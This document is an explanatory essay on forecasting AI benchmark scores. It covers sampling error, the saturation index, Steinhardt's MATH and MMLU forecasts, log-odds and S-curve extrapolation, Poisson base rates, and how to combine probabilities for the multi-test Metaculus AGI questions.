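Testing on ten times as many tasks cuts the error in a score by a factor of only about three. A rate of progress has more error than either score because it depends on the difference between them. If the best score rises from 70% to 75%, and each score comes from a separate draw of 500 tasks, the gain is 5 points with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so these scores alone don't rule out a true gain of zero.

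The formula overstates the uncertainty in some forecasts. When both systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than calculated. If a question resolves on those same 500 tasks, the forecaster doesn't need to know how well the models would do on others, and the remaining noise is the variation between runs.

The upward bias in the best of several runs also affects the best of several systems. If 20 equally good systems can each do 70% of the tasks and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 3.8 points above 70% on a 500-task test and about 12 points above on a 50-task test. Real systems usually face the same tasks, so their errors are partly correlated, which makes the bias smaller.

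A constant bias in the record would not affect the measured rate of progress, but the bias grows with the number of systems tested, which tends to increase over time. With five equally good systems on the 500-task test, the record averages 2.4 points above their true level. If 15 more equally good systems are tested over the next year, the expected record rises by another 1.4 points. On a 50-task test, it would rise by 4.6 points. The forecaster would see a slow improvement in the state of the art even though none of the new systems is better than the first five.

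### Measuring saturation

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, the gaps between the best systems' scores can become smaller than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which better models may later overcome.

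Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error in that gap:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were at least highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated.

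That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of tasks with its square root, so a 500-task test counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth-best scores 75%, their method gives a standard error of the difference of about 12.5 points and an index of 0.85, which is high. Using all 500 tasks would reduce the error to 2.6 points and the index to 0.03, which is low.

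Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny errors and almost never count as saturated. They also tried other settings. When they used the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring band. The ranking changed much less, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for estimating what share of them has saturated.

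The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score 20% gets an index of 1. They acknowledge that this would be stagnation and that a new kind of model could end it. This matters a great deal to a forecaster, because scores on that benchmark could still rise by 80 points, compared with four on a benchmark stuck at 96%.

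Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more tasks had lower values on the index, partly because the formula uses the standard error, and more tasks mean a smaller standard error and a larger *R*.

### The direction of the errors

Missing scores can make the estimated rate of progress too low or too high. Suppose the highest score on a benchmark was 40% in one January, 52% a year later and 64% the year after that, a gain of 12 points a year. If a database lacks the last score, it shows a gain of 12 points in two years, half the true rate. If it lacks the first and has an older score of 28% in its place, it shows a gain of 36 points in two years, or 18 a year. If it lacks the middle one, the two-year average is right, but all the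 progress seems to have come in the second year.

Late reporting makes the newest scores likely to be missing, which biases the rate down. But the analysis that Ott and colleagues cite found that Papers with Code favoured recent work, and missing early scores bias the rate up. The net effect on any one benchmark is hard to guess.

| Fault | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Newest record missing, or developers have stopped reporting | Down |
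| Early record missing | Up |
| Tests reject correct work | Down, especially near the ceiling |
| Models increasingly memorise or copy answers | Up |
| More systems compete each year | Up |
| Scores near the ceiling | Down |
| Revised task set | Up or down |
| Few tasks | No consistent direction, but a wider range |

These directions apply when the rate is used to measure how fast AI systems are improving. Some of the faults matter less when forecasting the score itself. For example, if models keep memorising answers at the same pace, a rate that includes memorisation is the right one to use.

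A longer record helps with only some of these problems. When scores are around 70% and each comes from a separate draw of 500 tasks, sampling error gives a rate measured over six months a margin of about 11 points a year in either direction. Over two years, the margin is less than 3 points a year. But a longer record does not restore a missing final score, and it is more likely to span a revision of the test.

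## Turning past scores into a rate of progress

Two forecasters can agree on every past score and still calculate very different rates of progress. Few forecasters publish enough of their working to show how this happens. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who organised the contest on MATH and MMLU, did so in July 2022. He explained how he and his research group had spent about an hour forecasting the best scores on both tests for 30 June 2023.

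### MATH: a rate from two scores

Steinhardt had two scores for MATH, 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022. The rate of progress is the 43.4-point gain divided by the time between the two dates. He put it at roughly 2.9 points a month, which fits a gap of 15 months. The dates are 482 days apart, or 15.8 months, so the rate is closer to 2.7. If progress continued at his rate for another year, the score would reach 85%, compared with 83% at the more exact rate.

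The end date affects the forecast far more than the rounding does. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record, and the result came out on the day the contest's first round closed. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* attributes the timing to coincidence. Steinhardt lists no score between 6.9% and 50.3%, so the same calculation on 29 June would have started and ended at 6.9%. It would have given a rate of zero and a forecast of 6.9% for June 2023, compared with 83% a day later.

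This happens because a best score rises in steps. Suppose the best score on some test jumps by 10 points every six months, which is 1.7 points a month. A nine-month window will include either one jump or two, so a forecaster using it will calculate a rate of 1.1 or 2.2. If the forecaster does this on the day of a new record, the window always includes two jumps and the rate is always too high. This bias is easy to introduce, because it is natural to update a forecast when a new record is announced. A window of several years would mostly remove it, but MATH had existed for only 16 months, and its best score had jumped only once.

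### Straight lines and S-curves

At 2.7 points a month, MATH would have reached 100% in January 2024. To avoid forecasts above 100%, forecasters often convert scores to log-odds before they extrapolate. For a score *p*, written as a fraction:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores have negative values and higher scores positive ones, without limit in either direction. For MATH, the calculation has three steps:

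1. Convert both scores. 6.9% becomes −2.60 and 50.3% becomes 0.01, a gain of 2.61 in 482 days, or 1.98 a year.
2. Add a year's gain to the latest value: 0.01 + 1.98 = 1.99.
3. Convert back with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.99)), which gives 88%.

For June 2024, this method gives 98%, while the straight line gives an impossible 116%.

The log-odds method gives the higher forecast for 2023 even though its curve flattens near the ceiling. A steady rate on the log-odds scale means that the score moves fastest around 50% and slowly near either end, so the method treats part of the record as a slow climb away from zero and projects faster gains after it. By contrast, the straight line gives the higher forecast for an invented test whose score rose from 50% to 80% last year. It forecasts 110% for next year, while the log-odds method forecasts 94%.

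For MATH, both methods gave forecasts well above the 69.6% that counted in June 2023.

The log-odds formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which often isn't true. Ott and colleagues note that random guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, and that wrongly labelled examples can make a perfect score impossible. A more general formula is ln((*p* − floor) / (ceiling − *p*)). If 5% of MATH's answer key were wrong and the true ceiling were 95%, the forecast for June 2023 would drop from 88% to 85%.

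The floor can matter more. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Claude 2, released in July 2023, and 47% for Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024. Extrapolating from those two scores to July 2025 gives 73% on a straight line and 72% with ordinary log-odds. Setting the floor at 25% raises the log-odds forecast to 83%, because the rise from 35% to 47% more than doubles the margin over guessing. Grok 4, released that month, scored 87%. The choice of floor moved this forecast by 11 points, though one success from two starting scores is not much evidence for the method.

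Two papers give some support for using S-curves, the shape that scores follow when their log-odds rise at a steady rate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-curve to the leading models only. A model counts as leading if no model with a lower value on the input variable scores higher. The paper tests this approach on six older benchmarks before forecasting newer ones, including SWE-bench Verified. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares an S-curve with a more flexible curve for the best scores on GPQA Diamond and finds them largely similar. But it plots scores against the computing power used to train each model, so a good fit supports an S-curve over time only if that computing power grows at a steady percentage rate and nothing else changes.

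### MMLU: which months to count

MMLU had more past scores than MATH, so Steinhardt could choose among several windows. He looked at three. The last column adds 12 months at each rate to the best score at the time, which was 67.5%:

| Window | Gain | Points a month | Forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 7.5 points in 3 months | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 11.1 points in 14 months | 0.8 | 77% |
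| July 2020 to December 2021 | 16.1 points in 17 months | 0.9 | 79% |
| Steinhardt's choice | | 1.2 | 82% |

He wrote that it wasn't clear which window was best and settled on about 1.2 points a month without showing how he chose that figure. None of his windows covers the whole record, which runs from July 2020 to March 2022. Over those 20 months and a few days, the best score he counted rose by 23.6 points, or 1.17 a month, so his figure is very close to the long-run average.

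That average is easier to defend than any of the three windows. Two of them stop just before the latest jump, which came from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and the other covers only that jump. The short window's forecast is also sensitive to rounding. It falls from 97.5% to 92% when "3 months" is replaced with the exact figure of 111 days.

The long-run average depends on two more choices. The first is whether to count the three months from the end of March to the end of June 2022, when no new record followed Chinchilla's. Counting them gives a rate of 1.0 points a month and a forecast of 80%. The second is whether to include fine-tuned models, which have received additional training for such questions. Steinhardt left them out, but a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 had already scored 53.9% in July 2020, ten points more than the version he used. Starting from that score gives a rate of only 0.7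 points a month and a forecast of 76%.

The same table of results can therefore give a rate of 2.5 or 0.7, even if every score is correct. Averages over a longer period are steadier, but using them means assuming that progress in 2020 is still relevant to progress in 2023. Steinhardt expected progress on MMLU to slow to about 75% of its earlier pace, adding 10.8 points in a year.

### Counting papers

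Steinhardt also used a base rate that doesn't involve scores. He listed six papers since the start of 2019 whose language models had set records across a broad range of tests: GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. That is about 1.7 a year over three and a half years.

To turn that into a probability, he treated the papers as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of exactly *n* in a given year is:

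P(*n*) = λ^*n* e^(−λ) / *n*!

For λ = 1.7, the chance of no such paper in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. The chance of one is 31%, of two 26%, and of more than two 25%. He guessed a lower rate of 1.1 a year for papers specifically on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none.

If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of neither appearing would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt raised the chance of no significant progress on MATH to 12% because he thought a year without one kind of paper would probably lack the other too, and because the makers of new models might not report a MATH score or use every known method. A trend line can't represent a year without significant progress, so counting papers adds a lower tail to the forecast.

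The 18% is uncertain. Six events in three and a half years are compatible with a true rate of 0.6 to 3.7 a year (the 95% interval), which gives a chance of no events in a year of 53% at the low rate and 2% at the high rate. The 18% also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because none of the six papers came out between May 2020 and December 2021, and then three came out within five months. Counting only the 12 months before the forecast gives a rate of 3 a year and a 5% chance of no events.

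New leaders now appear much more often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the index's lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. That is roughly seven changes a year. With λ = 7, the chance of a year without a new leader is about one in a thousand, and the chance of three months without one is 17%, the risk Steinhardt attached to a whole year.

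Even that estimate may be too high. At seven changes of leader a year, the Poisson formula implies that about three of the 17 leads should have lasted more than three months. Epoch AI reports that the longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Companies seem to overtake each other at more regular intervals than the formula assumes. But a new leader on the index does not necessarily set a record on the particular test in a forecasting question.

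### Other tests as the reference class

All the MATH forecasts so far, except the one from the count of papers, are based on past scores on MATH itself. Steinhardt thought progress would "almost certainly" be slower in future, and he used other benchmarks to estimate how much slower.

He used a graph from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on a platform for building tests. The graph plots several popular benchmarks, setting each one's first score at −1 and human performance at 0 so that tests with different scales can be shown together. *Dynabench* reports that models used to take decades to reach human level on a test, but routinely do so within a few years on newer tests. If 90% counts as expert level on MATH, as it did in the contest, the best score rose from −1 to −0.48 on this scale in the first 16 months, about half the distance to expert level.

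Steinhardt saw a pattern of large immediate gains followed by slower ones. He guessed that progress on MATH would slow, but only to about 60% of its earlier pace, because he could still see several easy improvements. That gave him a forecast of 71%. Each ten-percentage-point change in his guess moves the forecast by 3.5 points, so the forecast would be 64% at 40% of the earlier pace and 78% at 80%.

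A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* suggested a more systematic comparison of how much scores on many benchmarks rise in the year after the paper that introduces them. The commenter's example was LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. Its best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Adding that 41.7-point gain to MATH's first score of 6.9% would have given a one-year forecast of 48.6%. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH after 16 months.

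The match is striking, but the commenter picked LAMBADA after the MATH result was known. A base rate would require first-year gains from many tests, including those that showed no gain, and the commenter noted that the obvious source, Papers with Code, had gaps. First-year gains would also have been the wrong guide for Steinhardt's forecast, because MATH was in its second year by July 2022.

Forecasters who want to group similar tests have to decide which similarities matter. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that age and number of questions were the features most consistently associated with saturation. Whether a test was multiple-choice or open-ended made no meaningful difference. Neither did keeping the questions private, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

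They also found that differences in age can make comparisons between benchmarks misleading. Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. After accounting for age, the researchers found no support for the idea that multilingual benchmarks last longer. A forecaster who relied on the raw comparison would expect slow progress on a new multilingual benchmark because of its languages, which the age-adjusted results don't support.

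### Three shapes of progress

A class of similar tests can also show whether progress tends to be steady. Ott and colleagues used a type of neural network to sort the records of 654 benchmarks by shape. Some benchmarks report more than one measure of performance, so there were 1,079 curves in all:

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
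| Long stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Extending a straight line from the early part of a record would therefore give a reasonable forecast for fewer than half of the curves. The forecast would be too high for about a third and too low for more than a fifth.

These shares are only a rough guide to how an unfinished record will continue, because the network sorted each curve using later scores that a forecaster wouldn't have yet. Halfway through, a test whose scores are about to rise sharply, as MATH's were on 29 June 2022, looks the same as one that has stalled for good.

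The shape can also change as new scores arrive. In another part of their analysis, Ott and colleagues measure each gain as a share of the total gain so far:

relative improvement = (new score − previous score) / (latest record − first score)

When Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, its 43.4-point gain was 100% of the progress on the test so far. After the 69.6% result in 2023 raised total progress to 62.7 points, the same gain was only 69% of it. Measuring gains as a share of progress to date is good for comparing past progress across tests with different scales, but it can't show how much progress is left.

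The data also stop in mid-2022, and progress in 2026 could have a different mix of shapes.

### From launch to saturation

A forecaster who doubts that any rate will hold can instead ask how long tests usually last. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that most current tests saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives the example of METR's time-horizon tasks. No system could once do many of these tasks, but by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen.

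Well-known tests have mostly risen more slowly than that. The figures below include two scores on Humanity's Last Exam from Understanding AI, a newsletter:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (July 2020) | 67.5% (March 2022) | 1.2 |
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 50.3% (June 2022) | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (July 2023) | 87% (July 2025) | 2.2 |
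| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (late 2024) | 80.9% (end of 2025) | about 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (early 2026) | about 2.5 |

Four of the five rates are between 2 and 3 points a month, although the tests cover different subjects and years. That range looks like a sensible first guess for a new test whose scores have just begun to rise. At 2.5 points a month, a test would take 32 months to go from 10% to 90%, which is longer than the podcast's "year or two" for very good tests and far longer than its estimate for most tests.

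One explanation is that the five tests are unusual in having lasted long enough for people to track them for a year or more. A test that goes from 10% to 90% in four months gains 20 points a month, but it soon drops out of use and few people write forecasting questions about it.

A forecaster can't infer how long a test takes to saturate after launch from the share of tests that have saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found that, at a single point in time, the top models were hard to tell apart on 43% of tests under two years old, which is different from the chance that a new test will saturate within two years.

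### How the choice of tests biases the rate

Designers usually want a new benchmark to be hard for current systems, because a test that models already pass is of little use. A low first score is therefore partly a result of the design, and some of the later gain may not be progress.

Suppose two equally good models can each answer 600 questions in a pool of 1,000, and 450 of those questions are ones they can both answer. A designer tests the first model and keeps only the 400 questions it fails. The first model scores 0% on the new benchmark. The second can answer 150 of the 400, so it scores 37.5%. If the second model comes out a month later, the best score rises by 37.5 points even though AI systems have not improved.

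Real benchmarks are rarely so extreme, but some designers write questions specifically to be hard for existing models. *Dynabench* describes collecting questions over several rounds with a leading model in the loop. On tests like these, the first jump in scores partly reflects the difference between the model the designers used and the models that came later. A forecaster could reduce the problem by measuring the rate from the second or third record instead of the launch score, though this leaves a shorter history.

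Popularity also affects which tests have a usable history of scores. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest. Researchers put more effort into popular tests, so scores on them may rise faster than scores on an obscure test of similar difficulty. More attempts also produce more record scores by luck.

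The curve shapes above include only tests with at least five records over at least a year. This excludes tests that nobody could make progress on and tests that were solved within six months. The share of tests with steady growth may therefore be higher in this sample than among benchmarks in general.

Akhtar and colleagues face a similar difficulty with more recent tests. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from AI developers, but kept only those used in at least five reports. They later added other benchmarks to fill gaps, and acknowledge that widely used tests may still be over-represented.

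The direction of the overall bias depends on the question. A class of famous tests is the right comparison for a famous test that every company reports, and the effect of popularity does little harm there. The same class would probably give too high a forecast for a new test that may never become popular, since companies may not bother to run it.

### Do percentage points measure anything?

Some critics object to calculating rates from benchmark scores at all. They argue that a percentage score has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but what one point on a test represents depends on which tasks the designer happened to include.

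Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks. Ten take a person up to an hour, 40 take one to two hours, 40 take two to four hours, and ten take four to eight hours. Suppose the longest task the best AI system can manage starts at one hour and doubles every six months. The best score will go from 10% to 50%, then to 90%, then to 100%. Progress seems to slow sharply in the last six months, although the system has improved at the same pace throughout. If the designer had put 25 tasks in each group, the scores would have risen in a straight line, from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%.

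A sudden jump is just as ambiguous. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a test of 300 mathematics problems, it has solved 60 more. The gain could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from one new technique that works on 60 similar problems, and the only way to tell is to look at the problems.

Forecasters often need to predict only the score, which is the usual reply to this objection and answers a large part of it. For a question about the best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a point on that test is the correct unit, whatever it means for ability in general. But this doesn't justify extending a straight line, because the mix of tasks can make the best score rise faster or slower at any time. It also doesn't justify applying one test's rate of 2.5 points a month to another, as a reader might do after seeing the table of five tests.

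Converting scores to log-odds helps if task difficulty follows a bell curve, with most tasks in the middle and few at either end. Steady improvement then makes scores follow an S-curve, as they did on the first version of the programming test. But the forecaster has to assume this distribution. On a test with a cluster of easy tasks and a cluster of hard ones, scores would stall once models had solved the easy tasks, until they could solve the hard ones.

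Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* offers a different solution. A single test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good one from an excellent one if both score 100%. Models pass through the middle range quickly, so no single test shows a long trend. Epoch therefore links many tests into its Capabilities Index with this formula:

log-odds of score = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

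Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates models. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of results. If *C* rises at a steady rate, the formula predicts a straight line in log-odds on every test, with a steeper line where *a* is larger.

A steady rate of progress on this index would give forecasters a base rate they could keep using after a test saturates. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. But the rate again depends on the choice of reference class. The 14-point figure is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the figure for other models is 6 points a year.

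The estimated rate also depends on the period used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. A line fitted to the two years before that date would have predicted only a little over half of the progress that followed. Epoch sees support for this finding in METR's time horizons, whose growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

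Critics of the index reply that its units come from its formula, which assumes that the same S-curve, stretched or shifted, describes every test. They also point out that many tests added around 2024 focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If these tests separate such models more sharply than the formula allows for, some of the acceleration could come from the tests. METR's figures may not independently confirm the acceleration, since METR also combines a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. The critics present this as a possible explanation and don't claim to have proved that the acceleration was an illusion.

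Time horizons at least have a unit that everyone understands, but a forecaster still has to choose between a linear and a logarithmic scale. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier gains combined, though it amounts to 1.3 doublings, which is a large step but not an absurd one. Linear and logarithmic forecasts of time horizons will therefore diverge much faster than the 83% and 88% forecasts for MATH.

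## Several tests, one system

The forecasts discussed so far each concern one score on one test, but some of the best-known questions about AI require one system to do well on several tests.

Two Metaculus questions have this form. One is about when the first "weakly general AI system" will appear and has about 1,800 forecasters. The other is about the first "general AI system" and has about 1,900. Both were still open in late October 2026, with median dates of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI.

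### The criteria

| Question | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| | WinoGrande, or a comparable set | 90% |
| | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of human students, working from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| | Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |
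| General AI | Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
| | Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
| | MMLU | 90% average across all subjects |
| | APPS, interview level | 90%, with one program per problem |

In a Turing test, judges talk to people and to a program without seeing them and try to pick out the program. WinoGrande tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big." Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from 1984. APPS is a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and the interview level is the middle one. Both questions require a "unified" system, which rules out a collection of specialised programs joined together.

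Metaculus originally titled its question on weakly general AI *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It later made the title more modest but kept the same four tests as its criteria.

The question on general AI, which Metaculus opened in August 2020, has changed in substance. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording of March 2026, which requires only a 90% average on MMLU. An older version, still on display in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject. (Manifold is a forecasting site where people bet play money.)

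That deletion made the question easier. Suppose a system scores 91% in 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 40% in the last. Its average is 90.1%, so it passes under the new wording but would have failed under the old one. The old rule added 57 thresholds, and a better model does not always improve in every subject. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla beat its predecessor Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU but did worse in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

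Manifold commits to following the same criteria as Metaculus, but its page shows text that Metaculus has since changed. A forecaster who copies a probability from one site to the other may be answering a slightly different question.

### What systems have achieved so far

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of the tests for weakly general AI that models had passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

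This is a composite record of the best results from different systems. The entries need checking, but even if all of them were right, the tally would not show that any one model had passed three of the four tests.

**WinoGrande.** *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3 scored 70.2%, about 20 points short. GPT-3 may have done better on the older and easier Winograd set, but the question requires a "robust version". By March 2022, a system trained on examples from the test had reached 91.3%, while Chinchilla, a general model without that training, scored 74.9%. General models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably shrunk or closed.

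**SAT mathematics.** Blockchain.News describes GPT-4's result as roughly 75% accuracy, but the question's threshold is the 75th percentile, which is a rank among students, not a share of correct answers. The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle, because a model trained on ten or more SAT exams would not qualify even with full marks. One critic of the question thinks it very unlikely that leading models have seen fewer than ten, and doubts that developers would disclose what they trained on.

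**Turing tests.** Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports the view of four San Diego professors that human-level AI has arrived, and presents Turing's imitation game as a test that machines can now pass in text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine. Critics have added that a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, because most commercial models would refuse in a way that reveals they are machines. The two-hour test for general AI adds images and audio, so success in a text chat does not show that a machine would pass it.

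**Montezuma's Revenge.** The question names Montezuma's Revenge, although Blockchain.News suggests that the remaining game is Breakout or Space Invaders. The closest recent evidence is GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that its human testers attempted about nine of these short games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Success on them is encouraging but weak evidence about a game for which the question allows up to 100 hours of practice.

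The model car test requires only one demonstration. That makes it easy to resolve but hard to forecast, because there is no series of scores to extrapolate. Partial progress, such as a robot assembling half the car, doesn't appear on a leaderboard.

Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model averaged 90.0% on MMLU, using 32 sampled answers to each question. Yet Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a question about MMLU alone, was still open nearly two years later, in November 2025, with a median forecast of January 2026.

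Developers no longer regularly report scores on **APPS**. Wizwand, an automatically compiled tracker, lists results under more than a dozen combinations of subset and measure. Its best single-attempt score is 38% for the competition level, the hardest, but only 2.64% for the easier interview level, which suggests that it lacks results from strong models on the interview problems. A 2022 Metaculus question about the easiest level, *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark*, was due to resolve by the end of December 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026. Today's models may well solve 90% of the interview problems, but someone would have to run the test to confirm it.

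### Splitting the probability

It helps to forecast the parts of such a question separately. For a given date, let:

- *A* = for every threshold, at least one system has met it
- *B* = one system has met them all

*B* can't happen without *A*, so:

P(*B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Forecasts for individual tests, such as those in the previous section, help estimate P(*A*). They concern the best score by any system, so they contain no information about P(*B* given *A*), the chance that one system has passed every threshold if each has been passed by some system.

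Even P(*A*) does not follow from the single-test probabilities alone. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to meeting the thresholds on four tests. The chance of passing all four can't exceed 0.6, the chance of passing the hardest. It equals 0.6 only if a system that passes the hardest test always passes the other three.

The lower limit comes from the chances of failure, which are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If no two failures ever occur together, the chance that something fails is their sum, 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for complete success. In general, for *n* tests with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

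max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(*A*) ≤ the smallest *p*

If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.39.

Now suppose the forecaster thinks that, once every threshold has been passed, there is a 0.7 chance that one system has passed them all:

| Relation between the tests | P(*A*) | P(*B*), if P(*B* given *A*) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 0.20 | 0.14 |
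| Independent | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Hardest test passed only when the rest are | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Three forecasters could agree on every single-test probability and on the 0.7, and still give answers that differ by a factor of three.

The 0.7 would probably vary from row to row. If the four results rise together because general-purpose models are improving at everything, one model is likely to hold most of the records, and P(*B* given *A*) should be high as well. If separate teams pass the tests with separate methods, both numbers should be lower. The realistic range for P(*B*) is therefore wider than the range in the last column.

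P(*B* given *A*) also depends on how recently the last threshold was passed. Suppose that, once some system has passed it, there is an even chance in each following year that a single system will pass every threshold. The probability is then 16% after three months, 50% after a year and 75% after two years. Under this assumption, a figure of 0.7 would mean that the last threshold had been passed about 21 months before the forecast.

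### Testing and announcement

A qualifying system does not resolve the question unless people know about it. If *C* means that someone has shown publicly that the system qualifies, the full expression has three factors:

P(resolution) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *B*)

Multiplying 0.39, 0.7 and an assumed 0.8 gives 0.22, or about one in five, even though each factor looks fairly generous.

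The third factor matters most for tests that have gone out of fashion. A company has little reason to run APPS, build a chatbot that can pass as human and teach its model a game from 1984 just to resolve a forecasting question. But both questions also accept a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. For general AI, a committee of the question's author and two experts can also decide by majority vote. These routes raise P(*C* given *B*), though they add some risk that a question resolves on a claim that a proper test would have refuted.

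Under both sets of rules, the date that counts is the day the system and its abilities were first described in public, even if delays in testing mean that it is only judged to qualify later. If a model announced in 2026 is found in 2028 to meet every criterion, the 2026 date counts.

This may explain why, in late October 2026, forecasters predicting the date of weakly general AI gave a 25% probability to dates before 23 September, even though that date had passed a month earlier. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and only needed to be recognized. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

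### Four medians of 2028

People often forecast a set of milestones by giving each one a median date, the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening. If all four criteria have a median at the end of 2028 and are independent, the chance of meeting all four by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the median date for the whole set is later.

For the whole set to have a 50% chance of being met, each of the four criteria needs an 84% chance, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. How long after its median date a criterion reaches 84% depends on how uncertain that date is. If the dates follow bell curves with a standard deviation of three years, the delay is three years, so the median for the whole set is the end of 2031.

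Independence is a poor assumption here, because the criteria share causes. More computing power, better training methods and larger budgets help with many tests at once. Suppose there is an even chance of fast or slow progress. With fast progress, each criterion has a 90% chance by the end of 2028, and with slow progress, a 10% chance. Each one still has an overall chance of 50%, but the chance of meeting all four is now:

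0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%

| Assumption | Chance of meeting all four by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 6% |
| Shared fast or slow progress | 33% |
| All four always arrive together | 50% |

Shared causes also change what a forecaster should conclude from early successes. If systems have met three of the criteria by the deadline and the fourth result is unknown, the chance that they met the fourth is still 50%, assuming the results are independent. In the example with fast and slow progress, three successes are strong evidence of fast progress, so the chance of the fourth rises to 90%.

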